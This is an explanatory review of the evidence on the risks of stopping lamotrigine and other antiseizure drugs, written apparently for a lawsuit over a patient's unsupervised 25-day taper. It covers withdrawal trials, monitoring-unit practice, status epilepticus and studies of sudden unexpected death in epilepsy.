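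One of the eight trials tested lamotrigine, in people who had been taking carbamazepine or phenytoin. *Comparison of Lamotrigine Conversion Monotherapy Studies* (Caldwell, Hammer and colleagues, 2009) compares its results with those of the later lamotrigine trial. A 2026 review, *Advances in Sodium Channel Modulation in Epilepsy Therapy*, gives the result of a similar trial of lacosamide, another drug that acts on sodium channels.

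| Treatment after the old drug was gone | Patients who met an exit criterion |
|---|---|
| Weak treatment, eight trials pooled | 85% |
| Low-dose valproate, earlier lamotrigine trial | 80% |
| Lamotrigine 500 mg a day, earlier trial | 44% |
| Extended-release lamotrigine 250 mg a day | 34% |
| Extended-release lamotrigine 300 mg a day | 29% |
| Lacosamide 400 mg a day | 30% |

Withdrawal did not cause all of these exits. If a patient averages three seizures every four weeks and the seizures occur at random, about 8% of four-week periods will contain six or more with no change in treatment. Over 16 weeks, the chance of at least one such period is about 30%. The two-day criterion is even easier to meet by chance, because a patient who never had more than one seizure in two days before the trial needs only two in that span to meet it.

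The exit rates of 80% and 44% in the earlier lamotrigine trial are therefore more informative than the pooled 85%. Both groups gave up an established drug and had the same exit criteria, so exits due to chance should have been about equally common in each. Effective lamotrigine treatment kept roughly 36 more people per hundred from getting worse. This is the most direct trial evidence of what the drug can prevent in people with active focal epilepsy. It probably understates the effect of stopping completely, because the comparison group still had some treatment.

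The later trials are less secure evidence because they compared their results with the historical benchmark. *Efficacy and safety of conversion to monotherapy with eslicarbazepine acetate in adults* points out that people who stop taking carbamazepine tend to have higher exit rates, and that more patients in the old trials had been taking it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the choice of patients, but the gap between about 30% and 65.3% is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

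The participants in the trial by French and colleagues resembled Wan in some ways. Their median age was 32, and they typically had five or six focal seizures every four weeks before the switch. They withdrew their old drug over four to six weeks, not much longer than the 25 days alleged in Wan's case. However, they had first reached a full dose of lamotrigine, which replaced the old drug. Wan's parents describe the removal of a working drug and mention no replacement.

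The same trial shows how easily worsening can go unnoticed. Its doctors recorded that 9 patients had met an exit criterion, but analysts who checked the seizure diaries and other records counted 49. The doctors missed most of the cases despite having written criteria, regular visits and daily seizure records. A person tapering alone would have had to notice the same changes with much less help, possibly after seizures she could not remember.

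No trial could ethically test an unsupervised stop in people like these, let alone one hidden from their doctors. The trials used exit criteria to end withdrawals that were going badly, and patients who left went back to their previous drug or moved to another. The trials therefore show how often people get worse, but not what happens if they then keep cutting the dose, as Wan allegedly did.

### Sudden deaths in trials of added drugs

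Sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP) is too rare for an ordinary withdrawal trial to measure. In *Risk of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy*, Ryvlin, Cucherat and Rheims (2011) therefore pooled 112 trials in adults with drug-resistant epilepsy. Participants kept taking their usual drugs and were randomly assigned to receive a new drug or a placebo as well. The researchers compared deaths among people given a placebo with deaths among those given the new drug at a dose known to reduce seizures.

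The researchers classed 18 of the 33 deaths across all the trials as definite or probable SUDEP. The rate of these SUDEP deaths was 6.9 per 1,000 person-years (for example, 1,000 people followed for one year) on placebo and 0.9 on effective doses. The odds of SUDEP on an effective dose were 0.17 times those on placebo, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.57. Deaths from all causes were also significantly less common on effective doses.

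A difference this large is unlikely to be pure chance, but its size is very uncertain. The margins of error around the two rates are consistent with about 14 deaths on placebo and only three on effective doses, so three more deaths in that group would have doubled its rate.

The rate among treated patients also looks surprisingly low. *Seizures beget more than seizures*, a 2025 review, puts SUDEP at about 1 per 1,000 people with epilepsy each year, and at up to 9.3 per 1,000 among candidates for epilepsy surgery. The placebo rate is about what one would expect in drug-resistant epilepsy, but the treated patients, whose epilepsy was equally difficult, died at about the average rate for everyone with epilepsy. The real benefit may therefore well be smaller than sevenfold.

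Observational studies suggest a smaller reduction in SUDEP risk with treatment. *Ranking the Leading Risk Factors for Sudden Unexpected Death in Epilepsy* cites an analysis in which people taking phenytoin, carbamazepine or valproate alone had 30% to 50% lower odds of SUDEP than untreated people. Those differences were not statistically significant, and the review does not present them as compelling evidence of protection. Doctors and patients choose treatment for reasons related to risk, so these comparisons are harder to interpret than randomised ones.

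Ryvlin and colleagues studied adding a drug. Applying their result to stopping one assumes that if an effective drug lowers the risk of SUDEP by preventing seizures, especially tonic-clonic ones, losing it should raise the risk again. That seems reasonable, but the trials did not test it directly, because the placebo patients had not just lost a drug that worked for them.

Even at the placebo rate, the risk of SUDEP in any given month is only about 1 in 1,700. A patient could stop an effective drug, face several times the previous risk and still very probably survive the month. The share of deaths at the higher rate that would not have happened at the lower one is more relevant to the lawsuit. An odds ratio of 0.17 implies that this share is about 83%, with a confidence interval of 43% to 95%. American civil courts generally ask whether a cause was more likely than not, and the lower end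 of that interval is below 50%.

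## What hospital monitoring units see when drugs are withdrawn quickly

Some hospitals withdraw antiseizure drugs within days from people who still have seizures, because doctors need to observe the seizures. The patients stay in monitoring units, where staff record video and brain waves around the clock. These units have provided the closest observations available of rapid withdrawal in people with active epilepsy, and most of the recordings of SUDEP as it happened.

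### Why doctors provoke seizures, and how they protect patients

Surgery to remove the part of the brain where seizures begin can stop them in some people with drug-resistant epilepsy. To find that part, doctors usually need to record several seizures, but someone who has two a month may have none during a week in hospital. Kirby, Leach and colleagues (2020), in *Drug withdrawal in the epilepsy monitoring unit*, explain that a patient who has too few seizures may miss the chance of surgery or need another admission and another withdrawal. Lowering the doses makes seizures more frequent and helps them spread, but they still seem to start in the same place, so the recordings remain useful to the surgeon.

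Most units cut the dose by 50% on the first day and 75% on the second, and go further if they still need to record seizures. In their guidance paper, Kirby and colleagues advise that people with more than two seizures a week can usually stay on their drugs. They suggest that doctors also consider leaving treatment unchanged in anyone who has had status epilepticus.

Before the first dose reduction, the patient gives written consent and a doctor prescribes rescue medicine, often a benzodiazepine such as lorazepam into a vein or midazolam inside the cheek. The doctor also specifies the number or length of seizures that should trigger its use. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Safety and efficacy of rapid withdrawal of anti-seizure medication*, describe a unit in Chengdu, China, where patients had an intravenous line, which spares staff from having to find a vein during a convulsion.

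Staff restart the drugs once they have recorded enough seizures. Kirby and colleagues consider it safe to return straight to the full dose after a gap of up to three or four days, and they recommend another 12 to 24 hours of observation. Hospital patients therefore usually avoid the weeks of gradual dose increases that a longer gap in lamotrigine treatment requires.

Safeguards vary between hospitals. In a 2017 audit of British units, only 36% had a protocol for how quickly to withdraw drugs, and 68% had a written protocol for treating seizure clusters or status epilepticus. *Utility and safety of epilepsy monitoring unit in an inpatient psychiatric setting* (2025) describes a Japanese unit with infrared cameras for the night and equipment to track heartbeat and blood oxygen. Staff went to the room at once when they saw a seizure, but looked at the screens only intermittently.

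In a meta-analysis that Kirby and colleagues cite, about 7% of monitoring admissions involved an adverse event. Status epilepticus occurred in 1.5%, falls in 1.3% and injuries from seizures in 0.5%. Some accidents are specific to the setting. *Postictal self‐removal of intracerebral electrodes during stereoelectroencephalography monitoring* (Bratu, Carron and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of 591 patients with electrodes in the brain pulled them out after a seizure.

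### Fast and slow withdrawal compared

In a 1993 study at the US National Institutes of Health, Malow and colleagues withdrew carbamazepine over either 4 days or 10. The 4-day taper led to significantly more tonic-clonic seizures, according to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants.

Carbamazepine leaves the blood sooner than lamotrigine. Kirby and colleagues give it a half-life of 8 to 20 hours during long-term treatment, compared with 15 to 35 hours for lamotrigine. On the same 4-day schedule, lamotrigine levels would therefore usually fall more gradually.

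Kumar, Ramanujam and colleagues (2018) ran the first randomised trial of withdrawal speed in a monitoring unit, reported in *Randomized controlled study comparing the efficacy of rapid and slow withdrawal*. They assigned 140 people with drug-resistant epilepsy, aged 2 to 80, to rapid or slow withdrawal, with doses reduced daily, one drug at a time. Patients and staff knew which group each person was in, but the outcome assessor did not.

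| | Rapid taper | Slow taper |
|---|---|---|
| Daily reduction | 30% to 50% | 15% to just under 30% |
| Average time to first seizure | 2.9 days | 4.6 days |
| Average length of monitoring | 4.7 days | 6.6 days |
| Patients with a cluster of seizures within 4 hours | 11.9% | 2.9% |
| Patients in whom monitoring answered the clinical question | 95.7% | 97.1% |

Clusters were about four times as common with the rapid taper, but this was a difference of roughly eight patients against two. The groups did not differ significantly in tonic-clonic seizures, status epilepticus or the need for midazolam. Kumar and colleagues concluded that rapid tapering saved time without serious adverse events. However, the trial was much too small to rule out a higher risk of status epilepticus. At the usual rate of 1.5% of admissions, a group of 70 would have about one case, and doubling the risk would add one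 more.

Doctors also cut medication by the same average amount in both groups, about 68%, because they cut only as far as they needed to get a good recording. The trial compared two speeds of reaching a similar dose, so it provides less evidence about stopping the drugs completely. In an observational study that Kirby and colleagues cite, 52.2% of patients who stopped all their drugs had tonic-clonic seizures, compared with 18.2% of those who did not. How far the dose falls may matter more for convulsions than how quickly it falls, though patients in that study were not assigned at random.

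According to its registration, MedPath's *A clinical trial to study the effect of slow and rapid withdrawal*, the trial excluded people with a history of status epilepticus or more than one seizure a day, which probably made both tapers look safer. Commenting on the results of Kumar and colleagues, Kimford Meador, a neurologist at Stanford, said his own unit tapers even faster, and more than one drug at a time. But he said a doctor might go slowly with some patients, including those who have very frequent seizures, those whose seizures often spread rapidly, and those whose drugs control their convulsions while smaller seizures continue. Wan would be one of these patients if lamotrigine was suppressing convulsions as well as smaller seizures.

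Some units stop all antiseizure drugs on the first day. Liu and colleagues report on 110 patients, 75 of whom did this on admission. *Comparison of Acute Withdrawal and Slow Taper of Antiseizure Medications* (2021) compares 30 patients who stopped at once with 27 whose doses fell by 15% to 30% a day. Stopping at once shortened the average stay to 3.8 days, from 5.2 with the taper. Nobody developed status epilepticus, but 30 people are too few to rule out a substantial risk.

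### The few results for lamotrigine

Kirby and colleagues class lamotrigine among the drugs that a monitoring unit can usually stop abruptly. Its half-life is long enough to prevent a sudden drop in the blood level and short enough for most of the drug to leave the body during the admission. They assume that the patient is in hospital, and very few studies have examined lamotrigine separately from other drugs.

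Kettani, Song and Azar (2010), in *Severity and temporal pattern of levetiracetam and lamotrigine withdrawal seizures*, reviewed patients at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee who stopped lamotrigine abruptly on admission. Ten took it alone and 31 took it with levetiracetam. The average lamotrigine dose was 290 mg a day, well below Wan's 400 mg. Tonic-clonic seizures became more frequent than before admission, but no patient had one for the first time or developed status epilepticus. They concluded that stopping lamotrigine did not cause severe withdrawal seizures, and suggested that patients could safely stop it a day before coming into hospital.

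With only 41 people, the absence of status epilepticus could be due to chance even if the true rate were about 7%.

The timing is also a reason for caution. *Lamotrigine, levetiracetam, oxcarbazepine, and phenytoin withdrawal seizures in the epilepsy monitoring unit* (Haykal, Kettani and colleagues, 2011) apparently describes the same lamotrigine patients alongside people taking other drugs. In the lamotrigine-only group, tonic-clonic seizures peaked on day 5, when less than a tenth of the drug would remain in someone with an average half-life. The average stay across all the drugs was only about four days, so many patients had probably left by day 5 and the real peak could have come later.

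Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2002), in *Influence on Ictal Seizure Semiology of Rapid Withdrawal of Lamotrigine and Carbamazepine*, followed another ten people on lamotrigine alone through three days of normal treatment, three of withdrawal and three without the drug. Seizures became longer and more frequent. In seizures that spread and became convulsive, the jerking grew longer and stronger during withdrawal, but the stiffening increased only in the days without the drug.

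Researchers disagree about whether withdrawal makes seizures longer. CURE Epilepsy's *Study Finds Antiepileptic Drug Withdrawal Increases the Likelihood for Epileptic Seizures* (2019) summarises recordings from 128 adults with electrodes in the brain. Withdrawal made their seizures more likely but not longer. The researchers excluded status epilepticus, so their result doesn't rule out a risk of seizures that fail to stop.

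Lang, Willno and colleagues (2025) counted epileptic discharges, the brief abnormal spikes that occur between seizures, in 22 people taking lamotrigine (*Association of interictal epileptiform discharges and serum concentration of levetiracetam and lamotrigine*). One day after a dose reduction, the discharges were on average 5.3 times as frequent as before, and after two and four days about 15.5 times. They became less frequent again when doctors restored the dose. The peak estimate is very uncertain, with a range of about 4 to 27 times, and researchers disagree about whether these discharges help start seizures or help restrain them.

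Withdrawal may cause symptoms other than seizures. *Is there a lamotrigine withdrawal syndrome?* (2002) describes a 26-year-old man whose doctors stopped his lamotrigine and valproate within four days. A few days later he could no longer feel pleasure, and he had a tremor, sweating hands and a slightly fast heartbeat. His doctors suspected lamotrigine withdrawal, but stopping valproate could also have contributed.

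### Deaths on the ward

Very rarely, a patient dies in a monitoring unit while the equipment is running. Ryvlin, Nashef and colleagues (2013) collected these cases in *Incidence and mechanisms of cardiorespiratory arrests in epilepsy monitoring units (MORTEMUS)*. They surveyed 160 units in Europe, Israel, Australia and New Zealand about every patient whose heart and breathing failed during monitoring, and 147 units replied. They also invited units elsewhere to send similar cases, to learn more about how the patients died. A panel of experts reviewed the records, including video, brain-wave recordings and heart tracings where available.

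Of the 29 cases the researchers collected, 16 were SUDEP, nine were near-SUDEP (the patient survived), and four were deaths from other causes. Fourteen of the 16 SUDEP deaths happened at night. *Dead in the Night*, a review of sleep and SUDEP, notes that the recordings showed whether the patient was asleep in ten cases, and seven of those occurred during sleep.

The ten SUDEP cases with breathing and heartbeat data followed a consistent sequence. After a tonic-clonic seizure, the patient breathed rapidly, at 18 to 50 breaths a minute. Within three minutes, breathing and heartbeat began to fail. Some patients died then. Others partly recovered but stopped breathing for good within 11 minutes of the end of the seizure, and their hearts stopped afterwards. *If You Care About Autonomic Modulation* (2026) adds that activity was suppressed across the whole brain and the heartbeat slowed before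 it stopped.

*SUDEP in brief*, a German review, attributes the sequence to a shutdown of brain activity that reaches the brainstem, which controls breathing. In animals, a wave of electrical change seems to travel from the surface of the brain to the brainstem and silence the nerve cells there. Lying face down adds to the danger by blocking the airway and restricting the chest, and about three quarters of people who die of SUDEP are in that position.

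Staff began resuscitation promptly in the near-SUDEP cases but late in the fatal ones. The survivors' arrests may also have been easier to reverse, so the difference does not prove that faster help would have saved those who died. But the recordings suggest that help has to come within minutes, and the researchers called for better supervision, particularly at night.

For adult units, they estimated 5.1 SUDEP deaths per 1,000 patient-years (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 9.2). Because each stay is short, this comes to 1.2 deaths per 10,000 monitoring sessions, or about 1 in 8,300. They judged that inadequate supervision had probably raised the risk, and that drug withdrawal had possibly raised it too.

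They had good reason to be more cautious about blaming withdrawal. The rate in the units was close to the 6.9 per 1,000 person-years among placebo patients in the pooled add-on drug trials, who kept taking their usual medication. If withdrawal multiplied the risk of death and nothing else differed, the rate in the units should have been much higher. But having people nearby who could step in may have protected patients in the units and hidden an increase. Only a comparison with monitored patients who stayed on full treatment could separate the two effects.

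Further cases have mostly fitted the MORTEMUS sequence. In *SUDEP update 2026*, Ryvlin and Rheims (2026) describe a man who died at home during portable video and brain-wave monitoring. He stopped breathing after a tonic-clonic seizure, and then his heart stopped. He had had only three seizures in his life. His case shows that the sequence can also occur outside hospitals and in people without severe epilepsy.

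There are exceptions. Ryvlin and Rheims also count four recorded SUDEP cases with no seizure beforehand. Three of these patients had electrodes inside the skull, and the electrodes may have played a part. In three near-SUDEP cases, staff used a defibrillator to correct a chaotic heart rhythm after a convulsion.

### How much applies to someone at home

The plan alleged in the Wan lawsuit was slow by the standards of a monitoring unit. It cut the dose from 400 mg to zero in 25 days, an average of 16 mg a day, or 4% of the starting dose. Even the slow group in the Indian trial had doses cut by at least 15% a day. If withdrawing a drug rapidly adds its own danger, such as rebound, studies from these units will overstate that danger for a 25-day taper.

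But a hospital patient usually spends only a few days with little or no medication before staff restart it. Under the alleged plan, Wan would have spent weeks on a falling dose and then gone without the drug indefinitely. A small daily risk of a convulsion adds up over that time, so a study that follows people for four or five days cannot measure the total risk.

People in monitoring units also have more severe epilepsy than most people who take lamotrigine, so results from these units probably overstate the risk for someone who has been seizure-free for years. They overstate it less for Wan, whose epilepsy was still active. In some respects the results may understate the risk, because doctors often avoid withdrawing drugs from the patients they think are most likely to be harmed.

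Home and hospital differ most in the risk of death. A nurse who sees a convulsion on a screen can turn the patient over, give oxygen and start resuscitation, but someone who convulses alone in an apartment has no such help. In an American study that Ryvlin and Rheims review, researchers enrolled 2,468 people during video monitoring and followed them afterwards. Those who lived alone had 7.6 times the risk of SUDEP. Only 38 people died of SUDEP, so the figure is imprecise, and people who live alone may differ in other ways, such as how reliably they take their medication.

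One Dutch unit has had patients begin withdrawal at home, up to four weeks before a five-day admission. Kirby and colleagues report that 84% then had enough seizures on the ward and 1.7% developed status epilepticus there. Those percentages exclude anything that happened at home. Doctors directed the withdrawal, and the patients had a hospital bed booked for the end of it. Even with such arrangements, a consensus guideline that Kirby and colleagues cite would allow patients to stop their drugs before admission only in exceptional circumstances.

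## Population studies of missed medication, status epilepticus and sudden death

Monitoring units observe rapid withdrawal closely, but only for a few days and with staff nearby. To learn what happens to people at home over months and years, researchers use pharmacy records, hospital files and death registers covering thousands of patients. Most of the patients of interest had missed doses or had low drug levels, and few were following a planned taper. They were not randomly assigned to miss doses, so they may have differed from other patients in ways that also affected their risk. This problem, called confounding, affects most of the results.

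### Missed doses and seizures

*Long-term phenobarbital treatment is effective in working-age patients with epilepsy*, a ten-year study in rural northeast China, reports that in the first year of treatment, people who adhered poorly to their prescribed treatment had 14.8 times the seizure risk of those who adhered well. It also cites an earlier estimate that 31% of seizures are due to non-adherence.

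The first figure is a poor guide to lamotrigine, because phenobarbital is a barbiturate and stopping it can cause rebound seizures. Non-adherence may also look more harmful than it is, because patients whose seizures continue may decide that the tablets are useless and skip them.

### Lamotrigine levels in pregnancy

Pregnancy provides evidence about lamotrigine itself. Rising oestrogen makes the liver clear the drug faster, so a woman's blood level of it can fall even if she takes every tablet. This is closer to an experiment than missed doses are, because the fall doesn't depend on her habits or her doctor's view of her epilepsy.

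At steady state, the average blood level is proportional to the daily dose divided by clearance, the rate at which the body removes the drug. If a pregnant woman's clearance doubles and her dose stays the same, the level halves, as it would if she had halved her dose. *Pharmacokinetic changes and seizure outcomes in pregnant women taking second-generation antiseizure medications*, a study of three antiseizure drugs, found that lamotrigine clearance reached twice its usual rate in the last three months of pregnancy.

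Ding, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Pharmacokinetic changes and therapeutic drug monitoring of lamotrigine during pregnancy*, found a larger change in 12 pregnancies in China. Clearance roughly tripled by the second trimester, which would reduce the blood level to about a third if the dose stayed the same. For a woman taking 400 mg a day, that is like cutting the dose to about 130 mg. According to *Management of Anti-Seizure Medications during Pregnancy*, levels typically fall by 40% to 60%, but clearance changes little or not at all in about a quarter of women.

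Several small studies, mostly at single hospitals, found that pregnant women were more likely to have seizures once their lamotrigine level had fallen to about two-thirds of its value before pregnancy. Larger and more recent studies have not confirmed this threshold. A taper from 400 mg a day would reach it at about 267 mg.

In *Lamotrigine serum concentrations as longitudinal biomarkers for seizure risk prediction* (2026), Allotey, Junaid and colleagues analysed data from 183 women taking lamotrigine in EMPiRE, a British study that took monthly blood samples. Forty-six of the women had seizures during pregnancy or in the six weeks after birth. Blood levels of lamotrigine predicted who would have a seizure in the following week no better than chance. The researchers concluded that changes in these levels were not associated with seizures.

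The study's figures are more compatible with an effect than that conclusion suggests. The estimated seizure risk was 58% lower for each extra milligram of lamotrigine per litre of blood, with a 95% confidence interval from 84% lower to 13% higher. This result was not statistically significant, but it does not rule out strong protection. The first blood sample came about 16 weeks into pregnancy on average, when levels had probably already fallen in many women. Most seizures happened early, before the researchers had several samples to compare.

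The same study contains an example of confounding. Women who had seizures had started the study on an average of 329 mg of lamotrigine a day, compared with 219 mg for the others. This is probably because doctors prescribe higher doses to people whose epilepsy is harder to control, not because lamotrigine caused the seizures.

EMPiRE also included a randomised trial of women whose drug level had fallen by more than a quarter. Their doctors either received the blood results or adjusted the dose on clinical signs alone, and receiving the results did not reduce seizures. In MONEAD, another large pregnancy study, most women did not have more seizures as their levels fell. Some women stayed seizure-free through large falls, and others had breakthrough seizures after small ones.

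These results make it unlikely that the same danger level applies to everyone, and they suggest that many people can tolerate a partial fall in lamotrigine levels. They are much weaker evidence about stopping completely, because the women still had lamotrigine in their blood and doctors who could raise the dose.

### Status epilepticus after a fall in drug levels

The 2016 review *Status Epilepticus* attributes 34% of adult cases of the condition to a reduced dose, withdrawal or a low level of antiseizure medication, more than to any other cause it lists. The review draws partly on work by DeLorenzo and colleagues, whose 1996 study in Richmond, Virginia, is still a standard reference.

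The Richmond researchers found that 22% of adults with status epilepticus died. *Mortality, and life expectancy in Epilepsy and Status epilepticus*, a 2023 review, lists population studies in which the figure ranges from 5% to 39%. Many of these deaths result from the illness that set off the seizures. The 2016 review gives a death rate of 60% to 80% when the cause is severe lack of oxygen and 20% to 40% when it is a stroke, but gives no rate for cases caused by low drug levels.

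*Impact of Etiology on Mortality and Recovery in Patients With Status Epilepticus* (De Stefano, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) allows a comparison. The study followed 967 adults treated in Basel and Geneva between 2015 and 2023. A patient could have more than one recorded cause.

| Recorded cause | Patients | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | 98 | 1 (1%) |
| Known epilepsy | 355 | 12 (3%) |
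| Brain tumour | 137 | 18 (13%) |
| Bleeding inside the skull | 116 | 19 (16%) |
| Recent stroke from a blocked artery | 29 | 6 (21%) |
| All patients | 967 | 76 (8%) |

Only one of 98 patients died after withdrawal, but that result is compatible with a true death rate of more than 5%. De Stefano and colleagues do not define withdrawal, so the group may include people who had stopped drinking alcohol. After they adjusted for age, other illnesses and coma, no group of causes had a clearly different rate of death in hospital. Patients with epilepsy may therefore have died less often partly because they were younger or healthier than patients with strokes and tumours.

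All these patients reached a hospital alive. If someone dies alone at home from status epilepticus, hospital studies don't count the death, and it may be recorded as SUDEP. Hospital death rates are therefore likely to understate the danger for people who live alone.

Among adults with status epilepticus, 34% had low drug levels or had cut their dose, but this figure is not the risk of developing it after stopping medication. To estimate that risk, researchers would need to know how many people stopped and came to no harm. *Status Epilepticus in a Tertiary Care Hospital in Morocco* has the same limitation. Of 23 intensive-care patients who already had epilepsy, 14 had not been taking their medication as prescribed, but the study had no comparison group of people with epilepsy who had not developed status epilepticus.

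The share of status epilepticus cases that follow a fall in medication is uncertain. In most of the population studies, only about four in ten adults with status epilepticus already had epilepsy. If 34% of all cases followed a fall in medication, then most cases in people with epilepsy must have. In the Swiss study, however, withdrawal can account for at most 98 of the 355 patients with known epilepsy, or 28%. Doctors may have become better at preventing these cases, or the studies may have classified causes differently.

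### How common SUDEP is

Sveinsson and his colleagues reviewed every death in 2008 among 57,775 people in Sweden with a hospital diagnosis of epilepsy (*Sudden Unexpected Death in Epilepsy, Incidence, Circumstances and Risk Factors*, 2020). They found 1.20 definite or probable cases of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy per 1,000 person-years (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.52). A case is definite if an autopsy ruled out other causes, and probable if there was no autopsy but the circumstances fit.

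The researchers would have missed nearly all of these deaths if they had relied on death certificates. They identified 99 cases, including those that were only possible, but just one certificate gave SUDEP as the immediate cause. More than a third of the certificates did not mention epilepsy.

Newer studies have found similar or higher rates. Ryvlin and Rheims describe two studies in rural China that together followed more than 13,000 people. Dividing the SUDEP deaths by the time at risk gives rates of about 1.5 and 2.6 per 1,000 person-years, including possible cases. The rates of definite or probable SUDEP were about 3.8 in the American follow-up of 2,468 monitoring-unit patients and 2.6 in a similar French study, as expected in people with more severe epilepsy.

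### Who is most at risk

To look for risk factors, the Swedish researchers ran case-control studies, which compare people who have had an outcome with similar people who have not. They compared 255 people who had died of SUDEP with 1,148 living people with epilepsy. These are their odds ratios after adjustment for other risk factors:

| Risk factor | Compared with | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
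|---|---|---|
| Tonic-clonic seizures in the past year | No seizures | 26.8 (14.9 to 48.4) |
| Only other types of seizure in the past year | No seizures | 1.2 (0.5 to 2.5) |
| Living alone | Sharing a bedroom | 5.0 (2.9 to 8.6) |
| Sharing a home but not a bedroom | Sharing a bedroom | 2.3 (1.1 to 4.6) |
| Non-adherence noted in medical records | None noted | 2.8 (1.6 to 4.8) |
| Taking one antiseizure drug | Taking none | 0.79 (0.44 to 1.41) |
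| Taking two or more | Taking none | 0.48 (0.26 to 0.90) |

The risk of SUDEP varied greatly with seizure type. People who had only non-convulsive seizures had no clear increase in risk, while having even one to three tonic-clonic seizures in a year was associated with about 22 times the odds of SUDEP. Withdrawal could therefore raise the risk steeply if it causes a few convulsions in someone who had none before, but may barely change it if it causes only more focal seizures that stay focal.

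The American study that Ryvlin and Rheims describe gives a much smaller figure. People who had at least three convulsive seizures in a year had 3.1 times the risk of those with fewer. But its comparison group were monitoring-unit patients, some of whom had also had convulsions, whereas the Swedish study used people who had had no seizures.

Sveinsson reports that the odds of SUDEP were 67 times as high in people who had tonic-clonic seizures and did not share a bedroom as in people with neither risk factor. The researchers attributed 69% of the risk in that group to the combination, beyond what the two factors would add separately. This makes sense if convulsions often kill because help does not come in time.

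The circumstances of 329 Swedish deaths between 2006 and 2011, again including possible cases, support that explanation. Of these, 91% occurred at home, 58% occurred at night, and only 17% were witnessed. Among the adults, 75% lived alone. In all 49 cases where someone saw a seizure around the time of death, the seizure was tonic-clonic, although this result may be inflated because witnesses notice convulsions more easily than subtle seizures.

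In a British register, by contrast, 71.6% of 407 people who had died of SUDEP had been living with family or friends, according to Medicom's *SUDEP is an underreported cause of death in epilepsy patients*. The register relies on reports from people who knew the dead person, and relatives who shared a home may be more likely to send one. The Swedish researchers started from national records, so their figure is probably more representative. The two sources agree better on the time of death. In the British register, 80.8% of deaths with available information happened during sleep.

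### From relative to absolute risk

An odds ratio of 27 sounds like near-certain death, but it multiplies a small number. Of the Swedish people who died of SUDEP, 85% had had a tonic-clonic seizure in the past year, compared with 24% of the living comparison group. If the overall rate is 1.20 deaths per 1,000 people a year, the two rates are roughly:

- with tonic-clonic seizures: 1.20 × 0.85 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 4.2 per 1,000, or about 1 in 240 a year;
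- without them: 1.20 × 0.15 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 0.24 per 1,000, or about 1 in 4,200 a year.

The difference is about four extra deaths per 1,000 people each year. The calculation does not adjust for other risk factors, so the ratio between the two rates is smaller than 27. The rates are also averages, so the risk is higher than 1 in 240 for someone who has frequent convulsions and sleeps alone, and lower for someone who has one convulsion a year and shares a bedroom.

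If the overall rate also applies to people with a prescription, the same method gives about 2.7 deaths per 1,000 people a year among those whose records mention non-adherence and about 1.0 among other patients. Most people who do not take their medication as prescribed will therefore not die of SUDEP in any given year, even if non-adherence causes the whole difference between the groups.

### Missed medication and death

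Missed medication may not cause the whole difference. Depression, heavy drinking or poverty can lead people to miss tablets and can also shorten their lives in other ways. The association with SUDEP remained after the Swedish researchers adjusted for alcohol dependence, other substance misuse and education, but they could adjust only for what the records contained. The people extracting the information also knew which patients had died, which could have made them more alert to signs of missed medication.

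When the researchers adjusted for the number and timing of tonic-clonic seizures, the odds ratio for non-adherence rose slightly, from 2.6 to 2.8. This is hard to explain if missed doses kill mainly by causing these seizures, because the adjustment should then have weakened the association. A seizure count over the past year may be a poor measure of seizures in the final days, when a missed dose might matter most. Or non-adherence may be a sign of some other danger that the study did not measure.

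Pharmacy records provide a check that does not depend on what a doctor wrote. The odds of SUDEP were about three times as high among people who had last collected antiseizure medication 181 to 365 days earlier as among those who had collected it within 90 days. However, the 181-to-365-day group had only six deaths, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.5 to 19.

Other researchers have studied deaths from all causes, including many that were not SUDEP. In 2008 Faught and colleagues used claims from Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, to follow more than 33,000 people with epilepsy. As Sveinsson recounts, non-adherence was associated with more than three times the mortality, and a large British study had a similar result.

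Results from poorer countries are mixed. *Premature mortality of epilepsy in low- and middle-income countries* reports a study in Kenya in which mortality was 3.4 times as high in people who did not adhere to treatment. In Uganda, mortality was almost the same in people with poor and good adherence, at 8.0 and 7.4 times that of the general population. The Ugandan patients reported their own adherence, and people often overstate it, which could have hidden a real effect.

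Many people die of SUDEP without any known lapse in treatment. According to Medicom, 58.7% of those in the British register had never forgotten their medication, as far as the people reporting their deaths knew. Ryvlin and Rheims put non-adherence at 24% in that register and at 22% in a study that used drug tests after death. In Sweden, medical records mentioned non-adherence for 26% of the people who died and 12% of the comparison group. Missing medication appears to make SUDEP more likely, but most cases don't involve it.

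Non-adherence also differs from a planned taper because someone who forgets tablets usually still takes some of them, whereas a completed taper ends with no drug at all. Stopping completely could therefore be more dangerous than typical non-adherence, even if the patient follows the schedule exactly. However, doctors usually reserve planned withdrawal for patients they consider low-risk, and they can restore the dose if seizures return. The plan alleged in the Wan lawsuit had the regular steps of a taper, but allegedly without a doctor's supervision and in someone whose epilepsy was still active. None of these studies examined people in that position.

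In an older Swedish study, Nilsson and colleagues compared 57 people who had died of SUDEP with 171 living patients. According to Sveinsson, they found that dose changes were associated with a higher risk of SUDEP. But doctors change doses most often when seizures are out of control, so the changes may have been a response to the higher risk rather than a cause of it.

Sveinsson also points to deaths in hospital monitoring units. In all ten SUDEP cases with information about medication, doctors had cut the doses by at least half. This is weaker evidence of a link than it seems, because the units routinely make cuts of that size, and many patients who survived would have had them too.

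### Whether lamotrigine itself raises the risk

Some researchers have suspected that lamotrigine can cause sudden death. If it did, stopping the drug would remove that risk, even as withdrawal added another. The suspicion began in 2007, when Aurlien and colleagues reported an association between lamotrigine and SUDEP in women with idiopathic epilepsy, in which doctors find no injury or other structural cause. Their Norwegian study included only 19 deaths.

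Hesdorffer and colleagues then pooled four case-control studies and at first also found a higher risk of SUDEP with lamotrigine. In 2012 they adjusted for the number of tonic-clonic seizures, and the association disappeared. Doctors may have prescribed lamotrigine more often to people who had frequent convulsions and were already at high risk. Randomised trials are much less open to this bias, and in 2013 Tomson and colleagues found no increase in SUDEP across 42 randomised trials of lamotrigine.

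The later Swedish study also found no increase in women or in patients overall. People who took lamotrigine with other antiseizure drugs had lower odds of SUDEP (odds ratio 0.55, confidence interval 0.31 to 0.97), according to Healio's *Polytherapy improved medication adherence reduce risk for SUDEP in Swedish cohort* (2020). Lamotrigine alone was not associated with a significant reduction.

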